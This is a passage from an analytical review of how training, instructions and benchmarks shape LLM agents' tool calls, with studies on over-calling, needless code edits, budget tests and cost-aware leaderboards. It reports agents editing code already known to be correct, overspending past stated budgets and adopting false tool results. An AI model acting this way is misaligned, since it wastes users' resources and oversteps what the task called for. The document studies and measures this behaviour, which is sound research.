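Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in reverse, starting with a method that penalizes calls mainly on questions the model can answer unaided. When they removed the penalty, a 7B model's calls on one set of knowledge questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and its score fell slightly. Calls on mathematics hardly changed.

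Training with the task-only reward did not increase calls on every kind of problem for the larger, 32B model in Zeng and colleagues' study. Its calls rose from 1.4 to between three and four on AIME problems but fell from 1.0 to 0.5 on grade-school problems. The model became more selective even though the reward did not penalize calls. Perhaps this is because a model that makes fewer mistakes unaided is more likely to lose a correct answer when a call goes wrong.

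The experiments show that a task-only reward can produce calls that add nothing, and that including the cost of calls in the reward can remove them. But none of these models was told what a call costs, so the experiments do not show whether the agents would have made fewer calls if their instructions had stated the cost. That leaves open whether the agents had a habit of acting too much.

### When training makes calls disappear

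If the rollouts without the tool had succeeded more often in the worked example, task-only reward would have taught the model to stop using the tool. *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a system for training agents, reports that tool use fell in some tasks and rose in others. Agents that wrote database queries soon stopped running them to check the results, because they could predict most results. But agents that answered research questions searched far more as training went on, because they couldn't memorise what a search would return.

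*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images and could already zoom in on part of a picture at the start of training. Under standard GRPO, its accuracy rose but it stopped using the zoom tool. The same thing happened with a larger set of training questions. The paper suggests that rollouts that use a tool have more steps and so more chances to fail, but its experiments do not establish this.

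The lost tool calls are sometimes useful. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two ways of training a small 1.5B model. Both improved its accuracy in training, but with ReTool the model increasingly answered without tools. With the other method, it kept using tools and did better on new problems. A model that uses a tool badly early in training may stop calling it before learning to use it well, and a task-only reward does nothing to prevent that.

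Some developers therefore reward agents for using tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. The model called the tool substantially more often, including on questions it could already answer. Such a bonus rewards tool use even when it isn't needed, like the leaderboards that rewarded programmers for using more tokens.

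Training on success alone reinforces whatever raises the success rate on the practice tasks, with no built-in preference for action. It teaches an agent to make too many calls when calls help a little or do no harm.

### A leaning towards calling that predates the reward

A model may also have a habit of acting too much before reward training begins. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit inside six small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. (Their paper is different from the study by Wu and colleagues, which has the same main title, *To Call or Not to Call*.) Their test, When2Call, includes requests that lack a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask for a song to be played without naming the song or the device. The model should ask for the missing information, since no tool call can work without it. The models made a call in 92% to 99% of cases that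 required one, but they correctly held back in only 2% to 42% of cases that did not.

To find out why, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified one set of features that tended to be active just before the model called a tool and another that tended to be active just before it asked for more information. They then subtracted the average activity of the second set from that of the first to get a margin, *m*, and fitted the equation

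Pr(call) = *σ*(*βm* + *β₀*)

where *σ* now stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. If the decision depended only on which set of features was more active, *β₀* would be zero, and the model would call half the time when the two sets were equally active. In fact, the estimated chance of a call at that point ranged from 84% to more than 99% across the six models. The features for asking had to be clearly stronger before a model became undecided. Shi and colleagues call *β₀* an intrinsic bias towards calling.

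Equal activity may not mean equal evidence, because the two sets of features may naturally activate at different strengths. Shi and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the features and by retraining the autoencoders with different settings. The offset appeared with every rescaling they tried and in 34 of 36 versions of the autoencoders. It is therefore less likely to be a measurement artifact, but these checks don't establish what the neutral point should be.

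They also tried to cancel the offset by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it wrote its response. In the four Qwen and Ministral models, the share of cases in which the model correctly held back rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, while the share in which it correctly made a needed call fell by 2 to 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points. The adjustment did not help the larger Gemma model and made the smaller one worse, apparently because the chosen features did not separate good calls from bad ones in those models. Even where the adjustment worked, the models still failed to hold back in about half the cases where they should have, so the offset explains only part of the over-calling.

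Shi and colleagues then compared one of the Qwen models with its earlier version, which had been trained only to predict text. The earlier version already had the offset, with a 96% chance of calling at equal activity, against 89% in the finished model. It also made more false calls. So later training did not create this model's leaning towards calls and, if anything, reduced it. But the test covers single responses rather than long jobs, and one pair of models is weak evidence about agents that have since been trained much more heavily on tool use.

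### Other explanations

An agent can seem too inclined to act partly because its instructions tell it to act. Researchers have tested this by changing the instructions while keeping the model the same. Shi and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to ask first if the request lacked details. The smaller Qwen model then held back correctly in 77% of cases instead of 38%, but it made only 68% of the necessary calls instead of 96%. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. When instructed to edit the code, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left it alone in only 36.5% of cases, down from 60.5% without that instruction.

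Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the training tasks are a deeper cause. Coding agents train mostly on problems that require a change to the code, so a rollout that changes nothing nearly always fails. When it fails, it can't score above the average of its GRPO group, so the model isn't rewarded for abstaining. This follows from how GRPO works, but whether it explains the behavior of the agents they tested is a conjecture, because they did not train any. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with already-fixed bugs among its tasks and one without, and compare how often each leaves good code alone.

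Newer models still act too much. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs when told to review and fix changes that were already correct, though that instruction also invites an edit.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) offers another conjecture about why models that ration a limited allowance sensibly in an abstract game spend it at once when they have to write code. Practice problems in coding are usually unrelated and rewarded separately. A script written for one problem is useless in the next, so the model never gains by saving its allowance for later. Wang and Xu note that this idea is hard to check because the leading developers do not publish their training methods. The conjecture would better explain why models spend too early than why they spend too much.

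The effect of imitation training on how often agents call tools has been only partly tested. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the 7B model made about 1.4 calls per AIME problem before any training, 2.2 after imitating worked solutions and 6.8 after training with the task-only reward. Imitation may have added a little, but most of the increase came during training with the task-only reward. When Chen and colleagues left the imitation stage out of their method, accuracy fell sharply but the number of calls barely changed. The image model in *Diversity Over Frequency* had also learned to use tools before GRPO began, but it stopped using them regularly during GRPO.

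Models may also misjudge what they know. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools to measure their unaided accuracy. Qwen3-8B still made an average of 2.2 tool calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without them, and models in general did not make fewer calls as their unaided accuracy rose. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate their own knowledge. They then trained models on pairs of attempts at the same question, favouring the attempt with fewer calls. Calls fell by 23% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in a 32B model, and accuracy rose slightly in both.

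That result is weaker evidence for misjudgement than it seems. A model that correctly estimated it could answer without the tool, but had no incentive to save a call, would behave the same way before the extra training and respond the same way to that training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the model how likely it is to be right without the tool and check whether its calls follow that estimate.

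### Brakes that training already has

Few training runs let an agent act without limit, even when the reward depends only on completing the task. Zeng and colleagues capped each rollout at 16 rounds of tool calls and about 8,000 tokens. An agent that reaches either limit before answering usually fails, so the limits do discourage very wasteful behaviour. But they have no effect on an agent that stays below them. The 7B model averaged 6.8 calls, which was far more than it needed but well under 16. Chen and colleagues point out that a low limit can also cut off a sound attempt at a difficult problem, which then counts as a failure.

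Some training methods discourage extra steps more mildly through discounting, which multiplies the final reward by a number slightly below one for each step. With a factor of 0.99, a success after four steps is worth 0.96 and a success after forty is worth 0.67, so the agent has a reason to finish quickly. The advantage formula above has no discount, so a success after forty steps earns as much reward as one after four.

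Developers also use length penalties, which reduce the reward for long answers. Wang and Xu mention them as a common part of training for reasoning models. But the number of tokens an agent writes may be a poor measure of the resources its actions use. A search query takes a dozen tokens to write, while working out the same answer unaided may take thousands. If the penalty counts only what the model writes, it penalizes searching less than thinking, however much work the search creates for the site that has to answer it. Chen and colleagues also report that uniform length penalties tend to hurt performance on hard problems, which need longer reasoning.

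### Thinking instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) found what looks like the opposite problem in about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to repair real software faults. Another model rated each attempt from 0 to 10 for "overthinking", meaning that the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have been getting feedback from the code. The rating model had no information about whether the repair had worked, and its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they respond, averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

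The scale measures more than too little action. An agent could score highly by planning endlessly or by giving up without running a test, but also by issuing a string of actions at once without waiting for the results, which is closer to acting too much. The link between high scores and failure is also a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the long deliberation and the failure.

Cuadron and colleagues also found exceptions, though the models involved are now old. The large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had about the same overthinking score as its non-reasoning counterpart. OpenAI's o1 scored worse when set to think less, at 2.8 compared with 2.4. When o1 could call tools through its built-in format instead of writing commands as text, its score dropped from 2.4 to 1.1 and the share of faults it repaired rose from 29% to 48%. Much of its apparent reluctance to act may have come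 from an awkward interface.

Later work suggests that thinking longer can help agents choose better actions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that thought longer before each step made fewer tool calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, and solved more problems than agents that called tools quickly and often. But extra thought does not always help. When Gloaguen and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of cases in which it correctly left already-fixed code alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

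Shi and colleagues' results suggest why reasoning might help only sometimes. Turning on reasoning in the smaller Qwen model raised its rate of correctly holding back from 36% to 59%, and it still made nearly all the necessary calls. Reasoning strengthened the internal signs that a request lacked information, but it did not remove the model's tendency to call. When the two sets of features were equally active, the chance of a call was 89% without reasoning and 93% with it.

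## How to test whether an agent acts more than it should

Testers can check a finished agent for a habit of acting too much, even without access to its training. They can run the same task with and without a tool, give the agent a task that needs no action, or change the cost of acting. Only the third test can distinguish a habit from the sensible use of actions that cost little. But its result is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent's actions are worth, so the three tests work best together.

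### Comparing no tool, a forced tool and a free choice

Wu and colleagues put every question to a model under three conditions. In the first, the model has no tool. In the second, it must use the tool, and in the third, it decides whether to use it. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the tool helped on each question, and the third shows whether the model chose to use the tool when it helped.

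They define three terms. There is *need* for a tool if the model's answer without it falls below an acceptable standard. The *utility* of a call is the gain in score from using the tool, which is negative when the tool makes the answer worse. *Affordability* is whether the utility justifies the cost. Need limits utility, because no tool can improve a perfect answer. But a needed call may still have no utility, because the tool may return nothing helpful or the model may misuse what it returns.

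In the main test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, with web search as the tool. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them online. The score was the share of correct claims.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Own choice (share of questions searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
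| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

When the models could choose whether to search, Llama searched on every question and Mistral on none, although searching every time would have raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.83. Both would have done best by searching on a little over half of the questions. The test can therefore detect an agent that acts too little as well as one that acts too much.

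GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions, close to the ideal 39%, but it scored no better than it did without searching. It would have scored 0.94 if it had made the best choice about whether to search on each question. Counting its searches would not reveal that it often searched on the wrong questions.

Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably luck. The hindsight score uses the better of two answers to each question, and GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. The better of two attempts would therefore beat the average attempt even if searching had no effect. Anyone repeating the test can measure this by running the no-tool condition twice and taking the better answer to each question.

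### Calls that do harm and calls that do nothing

Searching sometimes made good answers worse. Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B gave 150 answers that scored 0.9 or more, and 32% of them fell into a lower score band after a forced search. Asked about "Sky Blue", for example, it correctly described the colour. After a search it wrote about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58. Searching was more useful for the 350 weaker answers, improving 44% of them. Repeating the no-tool condition would help here too, since some answers that score very well once will score lower the next time by chance.

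Models seem to rely too much on their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned plausible but false results. On average, the models adopted the false result of a web search 68% of the time, and false results often replaced answers that the models had got right on their own.

A call that adds nothing isn't always a mistake, though. Wu and colleagues also tested a free calculator. GPT-5.5 could solve one set of multiplication problems 99% of the time without it, but used it on 66% of them. These calls brought almost no gain, but they did no harm and cost very little, so they are not evidence of a habit. Llama3.2-3B's calls were a mistake even though the calculator was free, because the model did worse with it. It used the calculator on 97% of a set of word problems and got 2% of them right, compared with 18% without it.

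Wu and colleagues tested whether models make useless tool calls because they underestimate what they can answer without help. They asked the models separately whether they knew the answer or needed help, without describing the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's searches largely matched the needs it reported, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched on questions where it had reported no need. This evidence is rough because small changes in the question's wording noticeably changed the models' replies.

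The models' internal activity also seems to contain better information than the models use. A small classifier trained on this activity predicted need more accurately than most of the open models did when asked. When Qwen3-30B-IT could search on only 40% of the questions, it scored 0.78 if the classifier chose the questions and 0.74 if the model's own searches were kept until the allowance ran out. Predicting utility worked less well, since utility also depends on what the tool will return.

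### What happened when the instructions stated a cost

Wu and colleagues then added a price for each search to the instructions, along with a total budget of $10,000 for the 500 questions. At $50 a search, for example, the budget covered 200 searches. The instructions also gave the number of questions answered and searches made so far, and one version stated how many more searches the model could afford.

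When shown how many searches remained, most of the six open models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within budget. Llama and Mistral hardly responded to the price, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50. When the models had to work out the number of remaining searches themselves, all failed to control their spending.

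This shows that stating a cost does not reliably reduce calls, but it doesn't show that models habitually ignore prices. The instructions didn't include the value of a good answer, and a $50 search is worth buying if a correct paragraph is worth $500 but not if it is worth $5. The experiment mainly measures whether a model can keep to a budget, which also requires it to count its searches and save some for later questions.

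The set-up also limited models to one search per question and 512 tokens per reply. Three people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers, but two of them disputed only a few verdicts and the third disputed largely different ones, so the check is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o was wrong.

### Giving the agent nothing to do

Testers can avoid estimating the gain from each action by using tasks where the gain is zero, so that any cost makes acting wasteful. Gloaguen and colleagues built such a test, FixedBench, from 200 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of Python repair tasks. They applied the correct repair before the agent started, so the agent should have left the code alone. It could still add tests or comments without penalty. The five models they tested made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

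The instructions had a large effect. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each agent correctly left fixed code alone, and the last two show how often it repaired bugs that were still there.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6, left alone | GPT-5.4 mini, left alone | Sonnet 4.6, repaired | GPT-5.4 mini, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
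| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Asking agents to reproduce the bug first did not help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. It helped only when the instructions also said that the agent could report that the bug was gone and change nothing. Extra thinking made no significant difference.

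Judging by the agents' records, an agent that edits code it knows to be correct probably assumes that the user wants an edit. Under each of the last two sets of instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs. With the explicit option to stop, it left the code alone about as often. Without that option, it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so it must often have edited code it had already found to be correct. GPT-5.4 classified these records and made some errors when compared with human readers, but the difference between 80% and 65.5% is large.

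The available evidence also affected how often the agent made needless edits. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and had the agent set up the software itself, Sonnet 4.6 left already fixed code alone in 50% of cases instead of 65%. Adding a test that confirmed the repair raised the figure to 73%. The agent had checked the project's history about twice as often in runs that ended correctly as in runs that ended with a needless edit.

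### Checking that the agent still acts when it should

An agent that never did anything would get a perfect score on FixedBench, so Gloaguen and colleagues made a second set of 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. These half-fixed bugs still needed an edit. The table shows how often the agents changed the code.

| Agent and instructions | Edited fully fixed code (should be 0%) | Edited half-fixed code (should be 100%) |
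|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35% | 29% |
| Sonnet 4.6, fix it or report that it is gone | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fix it or report that it is gone | 12% | 6% |

The instructions that worked well on fixed code made the agents leave even more of the broken code alone. Neither agent edited the code more often when it needed an edit than when it didn't. Their larger problem seems to be telling a working repair from a plausible one that fails. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the needless edits as an action bias, but agents that simply leaned towards acting would have edited nearly all of the half-fixed code as well.

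The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because the half-fixed bugs were harder. With the failed repairs removed, the agents could fix only about a quarter of these bugs. But an agent that can't fix a bug may still notice it, and these agents mostly didn't try.

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks that call for action and tasks that don't in a single test. An agent sees a change to a program, or a report that something is missing from its documentation, and decides whether the documentation needs an update. The main test has 82 cases that need one and 35 that do not.

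| Model | Updated when it should | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3% | 28.6% |

The agents that missed the fewest updates made the most needless edits. GPT-5.5 made 25 needless edits and missed three updates, while Opus 4.8 made five needless edits and missed 17 updates. GPT-5.5 would be the better choice of the two only if a missed update did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a needless edit. This comparison counts only the decision to edit, not the quality of the edits. Differences of a few cases mean little, because there were only 35 cases and each agent tried each one once.

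These agents distinguish the two kinds of case much better than the agents in FixedBench, though the tasks are different. Holding back is also common on simpler tasks. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models access to tools and asked them questions they should have answered directly. Most did, but the Llama-3.1 models called a tool anyway. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 percentage points on these questions.

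### How much people over-edit

Coding agents, like people, sometimes make unnecessary edits. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful pieces of work by coding agents running 18 recent models. They undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On the bugs from SWE-bench Verified, on average 11% of the code blocks in an agent's repair were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' repairs. The agents changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation.

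Tests can miss a change that matters, so Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter check. They counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's repair did. By this measure, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. But the check uses the developer's repair as the standard, which favours the developers.

Current agents don't clearly over-edit more than people when fixing a real bug. The larger excess in FixedBench occurs when the task needs no edit. FixedBench has no comparable figure for how often people change code that someone else has already fixed.

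### A game about when to spend

An agent in FixedBench loses nothing by making a needless edit, so the test can't show whether a loss would stop it. Wang and Xu designed a game, AllocBench, in which they could set how much an agent loses by acting. The agent sees 60 items, one at a time, and each belongs to one of eight types. In the standard version it can claim up to three types. Claiming a type earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type, while passing earns nothing.

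The agent is told that there are eight types but not how common each one is. Three types make up 85% of the items on average, and at least one rare type always appears among the first three items, so an agent that claims whatever it sees first will probably waste a claim. Waiting until a type appears again usually works better.

Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences of items in four ways. The figures show first-sight commitment, the share of an agent's claims that it made the first time a type appeared.

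| What the agent sees, and how it claims a type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls; it writes "keep" or "pass" | 28% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| Mathematical problems; it calls a tool to claim the type | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| The same problems; it must submit code, which nobody grades | 99% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| The same problems; it must write a working script and reuse it | 100% | 99% | 88% | 100% |

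Most of the models waited in the coloured-ball game but rushed when they had to write code. GPT-5.6 Sol was still fairly patient when nobody graded the code, but not when its script had to work. In the ball game, Opus 4.8 noted early on that it needed more information. In the last version, it began writing a script for the first problem without mentioning its limited budget.

A high rate of claiming types at first sight in one version is weak evidence of bad judgement, because doing so is a clear mistake only for someone who knows how Wang and Xu built the sequences. On sequences like theirs, waiting for a second appearance earns 43.0 points on average and claiming at first sight earns 34.6. But an agent that considers every mix of types equally likely would expect 37.0 points from waiting and 36.7 from claiming at once. The change in the rate between versions is stronger evidence, because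 the best strategy stayed the same.

An agent can claim too early without claiming too often. In the version with working scripts, GPT-5.4 mini wrote no script in 13 of the 24 sequences. Its rate of 88% covers only the 25 scripts it did write, and its bigger failing in that version was doing too little.

### Raising the price from 0 to 24

Wang and Xu ran their price test on only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They charged it a fixed number of points per claim and stated both the charge and each item's value in the instructions. They also varied the number of claims it could make. The table shows how often Haiku claimed a type the first time that type appeared, as a share of its chances to do so.

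| Version and number of claims allowed | Price 0 | Price 10 | Price 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, one claim | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Balls, three claims | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| Balls, five claims | 35% | 17% | 5% |
| Code required, one claim | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Code required, three claims | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Code required, five claims | 100% | 100% | 99% |

In the ball game, early claims became much rarer as the price rose, which looks like a sensible response. But when Haiku had to submit code, it kept claiming types at first sight between 85% and 100% of the time, which looks like a habit of favoring action.

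In the ball game, however, even the most common type in a sequence appears only about 19 or 20 times on average, so a claim almost never earns back a price of 24. The right choice is nearly always to claim nothing. With one claim allowed, Haiku still used it in every sequence and lost 10.5 points on average, or 14.1 when it had to submit code. The price made Haiku wait longer and choose a better type, but never led it to decline. Measured as the change in how often an agent acts, the price response with one claim allowed was zero in both versions.

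Haiku can respond to prices in other settings. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how models choose between bookings, ranks Claude Haiku 4.5 among the eight most price-sensitive models. Choosing the cheaper of two bookings may be easier than deciding to buy nothing, because the agent still makes a purchase. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests testing an agent on the decision it will face in use.

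Wang and Xu's evidence has other limits. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the test used 24 artificial sequences. The two GPT models in the wider study ran with reasoning turned off because OpenAI's interface did not support using tools with it on. Real tasks rarely fall into eight neat types, and their value is harder to state. The price test is a good reason to check whether newer agents ignore prices when they write code, but it doesn't show that they do.

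### A small test plan

The following plan combines the three tests for an agent that answers questions and can search up to four times. A right answer is worth $10.

1. Collect 200 questions. Leave 100 as they are, and attach to each of the others a note that contains an answer. In 50 cases the note is correct and the agent has no need to search. In the other 50 it looks just as good but is out of date.
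2. Measure what searching is worth. Make the agent answer each question with exactly zero, one, two, three and four searches, three times each, which takes 3,000 runs. Average the results over each group of questions. Picking the best run for each question would count luck as gain.
3. Let the agent choose how often to search at five prices: nothing, 15 cents, 40 cents, 90 cents and $2. Use the same sentence each time and change only the number. State that a right answer earns $10 and that the cost of searching comes off the total. This takes another 1,000 runs.
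4. In separate copies of some runs, stop the agent just before a search and ask how much it expects the search to raise its chance of being right. Asking in the main runs could change what it does next.

Suppose the four searches on the ordinary questions are worth $1.20, 60 cents, 20 cents and 10 cents, as in the earlier example. Four kinds of agent would behave as follows. The second estimates that every search is worth two and a half times its real value.

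| Agent | Searches when free | At 15 cents | At 40 cents | At 90 cents | At $2 | Net gain from searching at 40 cents | Net gain at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs cost against gain correctly | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Overestimates what searches gain | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $0.80 | –$0.80 |
| Ignores the price | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $0.50 | –$5.90 |
| Stops whenever a search costs anything | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

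The test needs several prices to tell the four agents apart, because they all look the same when searching is free, and the first two still look similar at 40 cents. The agent that overestimates the value of its searches spends too much, but it does respond to price, and its answers in step 4 would reveal the error. The agent that ignores the price is the clearest case of a habit. The agent that stops searching whenever searches cost money wastes no money, but at 40 cents it gives up more value than the agent that ignores the price.

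The questions with notes show whether an agent cuts the right searches. As the price rises, a good agent should stop searching on questions with correct notes well before it stops on those with outdated notes. If it cuts both equally, it is acting less without choosing better when to act, as agents in FixedBench did when the instructions offered them a way to stop. With 50 questions in each group, a measured rate could be off by up to 14 percentage points, so detecting a small difference would take more questions.

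If the number of searches stays flat as the price rises, it is worth repeating step 3 with a running total of spending in view before concluding that the agent has a habit, because it may have lost track of its spending. The test should also use the tasks and tools the agent will have in practice. Haiku's patience in the ball game would have poorly predicted how it behaved when it had to write code.

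## Scoring agents on what they spend as well as what they achieve

Most people choosing an agent look up its success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, rather than run a pricing experiment on it. If the benchmark ranks agents only by their successes, developers can improve their agents' rankings by making them try more often and check more, even if each extra dollar achieves very little.

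### Two agents and one ranking

As an illustration, suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks at $1 a task and agent B solves 83% at $9 a task. B ranks first on success rate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result on 100 tasks | 80 solved for $100 | 83 solved for $900 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.25 | $10.84 |
| Cost of each additional success | – | $267 |

B's three additional successes cost $800, so B is worth its price only if solving a task is worth more than about $267. This applies the earlier rule for a single search to a whole agent. A shop that wants draft replies to customers should choose A, but a bank looking for security flaws, any of which could cost it thousands, has a reason to choose B.

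Cost per solved task isn't enough to choose between A and B. B averages $10.84 per solved task, but each success beyond A's 80 costs $267, which is too much for someone who values a solution at $50. A low average can also mislead when an agent solves few tasks. An agent that spends 5 cents a task and solves 10% of them spends only 50 cents per solved task.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the measure for a single problem as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If that chance is 0.8 and the attempts are independent, it takes 1.25 attempts on average to get a solution. Dividing a benchmark's average cost per attempt by its success rate can give the same number, but that number may not be the expected cost of solving each task. If an agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never the other 20, retrying won't help with those 20, and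 their cost per solution is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore include the fee of a human expert as an alternative, which caps the cost.

Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure. If a test reveals the failure, the best plan is to run A on every task and B only where A fails. That costs $2.80 a task on average ($1 plus a fifth of $9) and solves whatever either agent would solve. Running B alone makes sense only when success is very valuable and failure is hard to detect.

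### From retrying to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made the case for controlling for cost by comparing elaborate agents with very simple alternatives. The researchers re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of their alternatives called the model again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best of the published agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than this retrying method, and the third cost over 50 times more. The published agents' developers had credited planning and reflection for gains that retrying alone could have produced.

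HumanEval is easy and comes with tests, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help more on harder work. The models are also long out of date. But the argument about measurement still holds, because you can't tell from a success rate whether an agent is better designed or just made more attempts.

Much of the same team then built a leaderboard that records costs, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and varied the scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and control software around the model. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000. For each benchmark they plotted accuracy against dollars and drew the frontier, the line through the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only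 one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 rollouts. Each cost it lists is for running a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | Costlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o4-mini, 9.2% for $1.74 | o3, 9.2% for $111 |
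| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | o4-mini, 56% for $11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56% for $42 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (bug fixing) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68% for $506 | Claude Opus 4.1, 68% for $1,351 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | GPT-5, 42.3% for $171 | Claude Sonnet 4, 40.0% for $1,577 |

Only the bug-fixing pair used the same scaffold, so the other gaps don't come from the models alone. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87 with the Claude Code scaffold. Its score rose to 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand, and Princeton University has declared the benchmark solved. The team has also stopped adding new models to the site while it works on measuring reliability, so the site no longer covers the most advanced models.

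Tests from November 2026 show similar gaps among newer models. In *EverydayBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each completed 54.55% of everyday digital tasks, but Opus's token cost was 37% of Fable's. In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), where agents build three-dimensional scenes, Sol scored 66.0 at about $1 per task, while Opus scored 62.3 at about $21 per task.

### What extra reasoning buys

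Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher reasoning setting with a lower one in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 combinations. They summarise this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, which is too strong, because the 21 include ties and about half of the comparisons would go each way if effort made no difference. The result is better evidence that the extra spending often did not improve accuracy.

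Some newer models improve a great deal at higher effort settings. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose by 26 percentage points from the lowest effort to the highest, and OpenAI's Astra 6.2's rose by 13.5. But Astra at low effort averaged six reasoning tokens per run and passed as often as a Gemini 4 model that averaged 41,299. In *EverydayBench*, the highest effort raised GPT-6 Sol's pass rate from 30% to 45% but multiplied its cost by five, so each completed task cost over three times as much.

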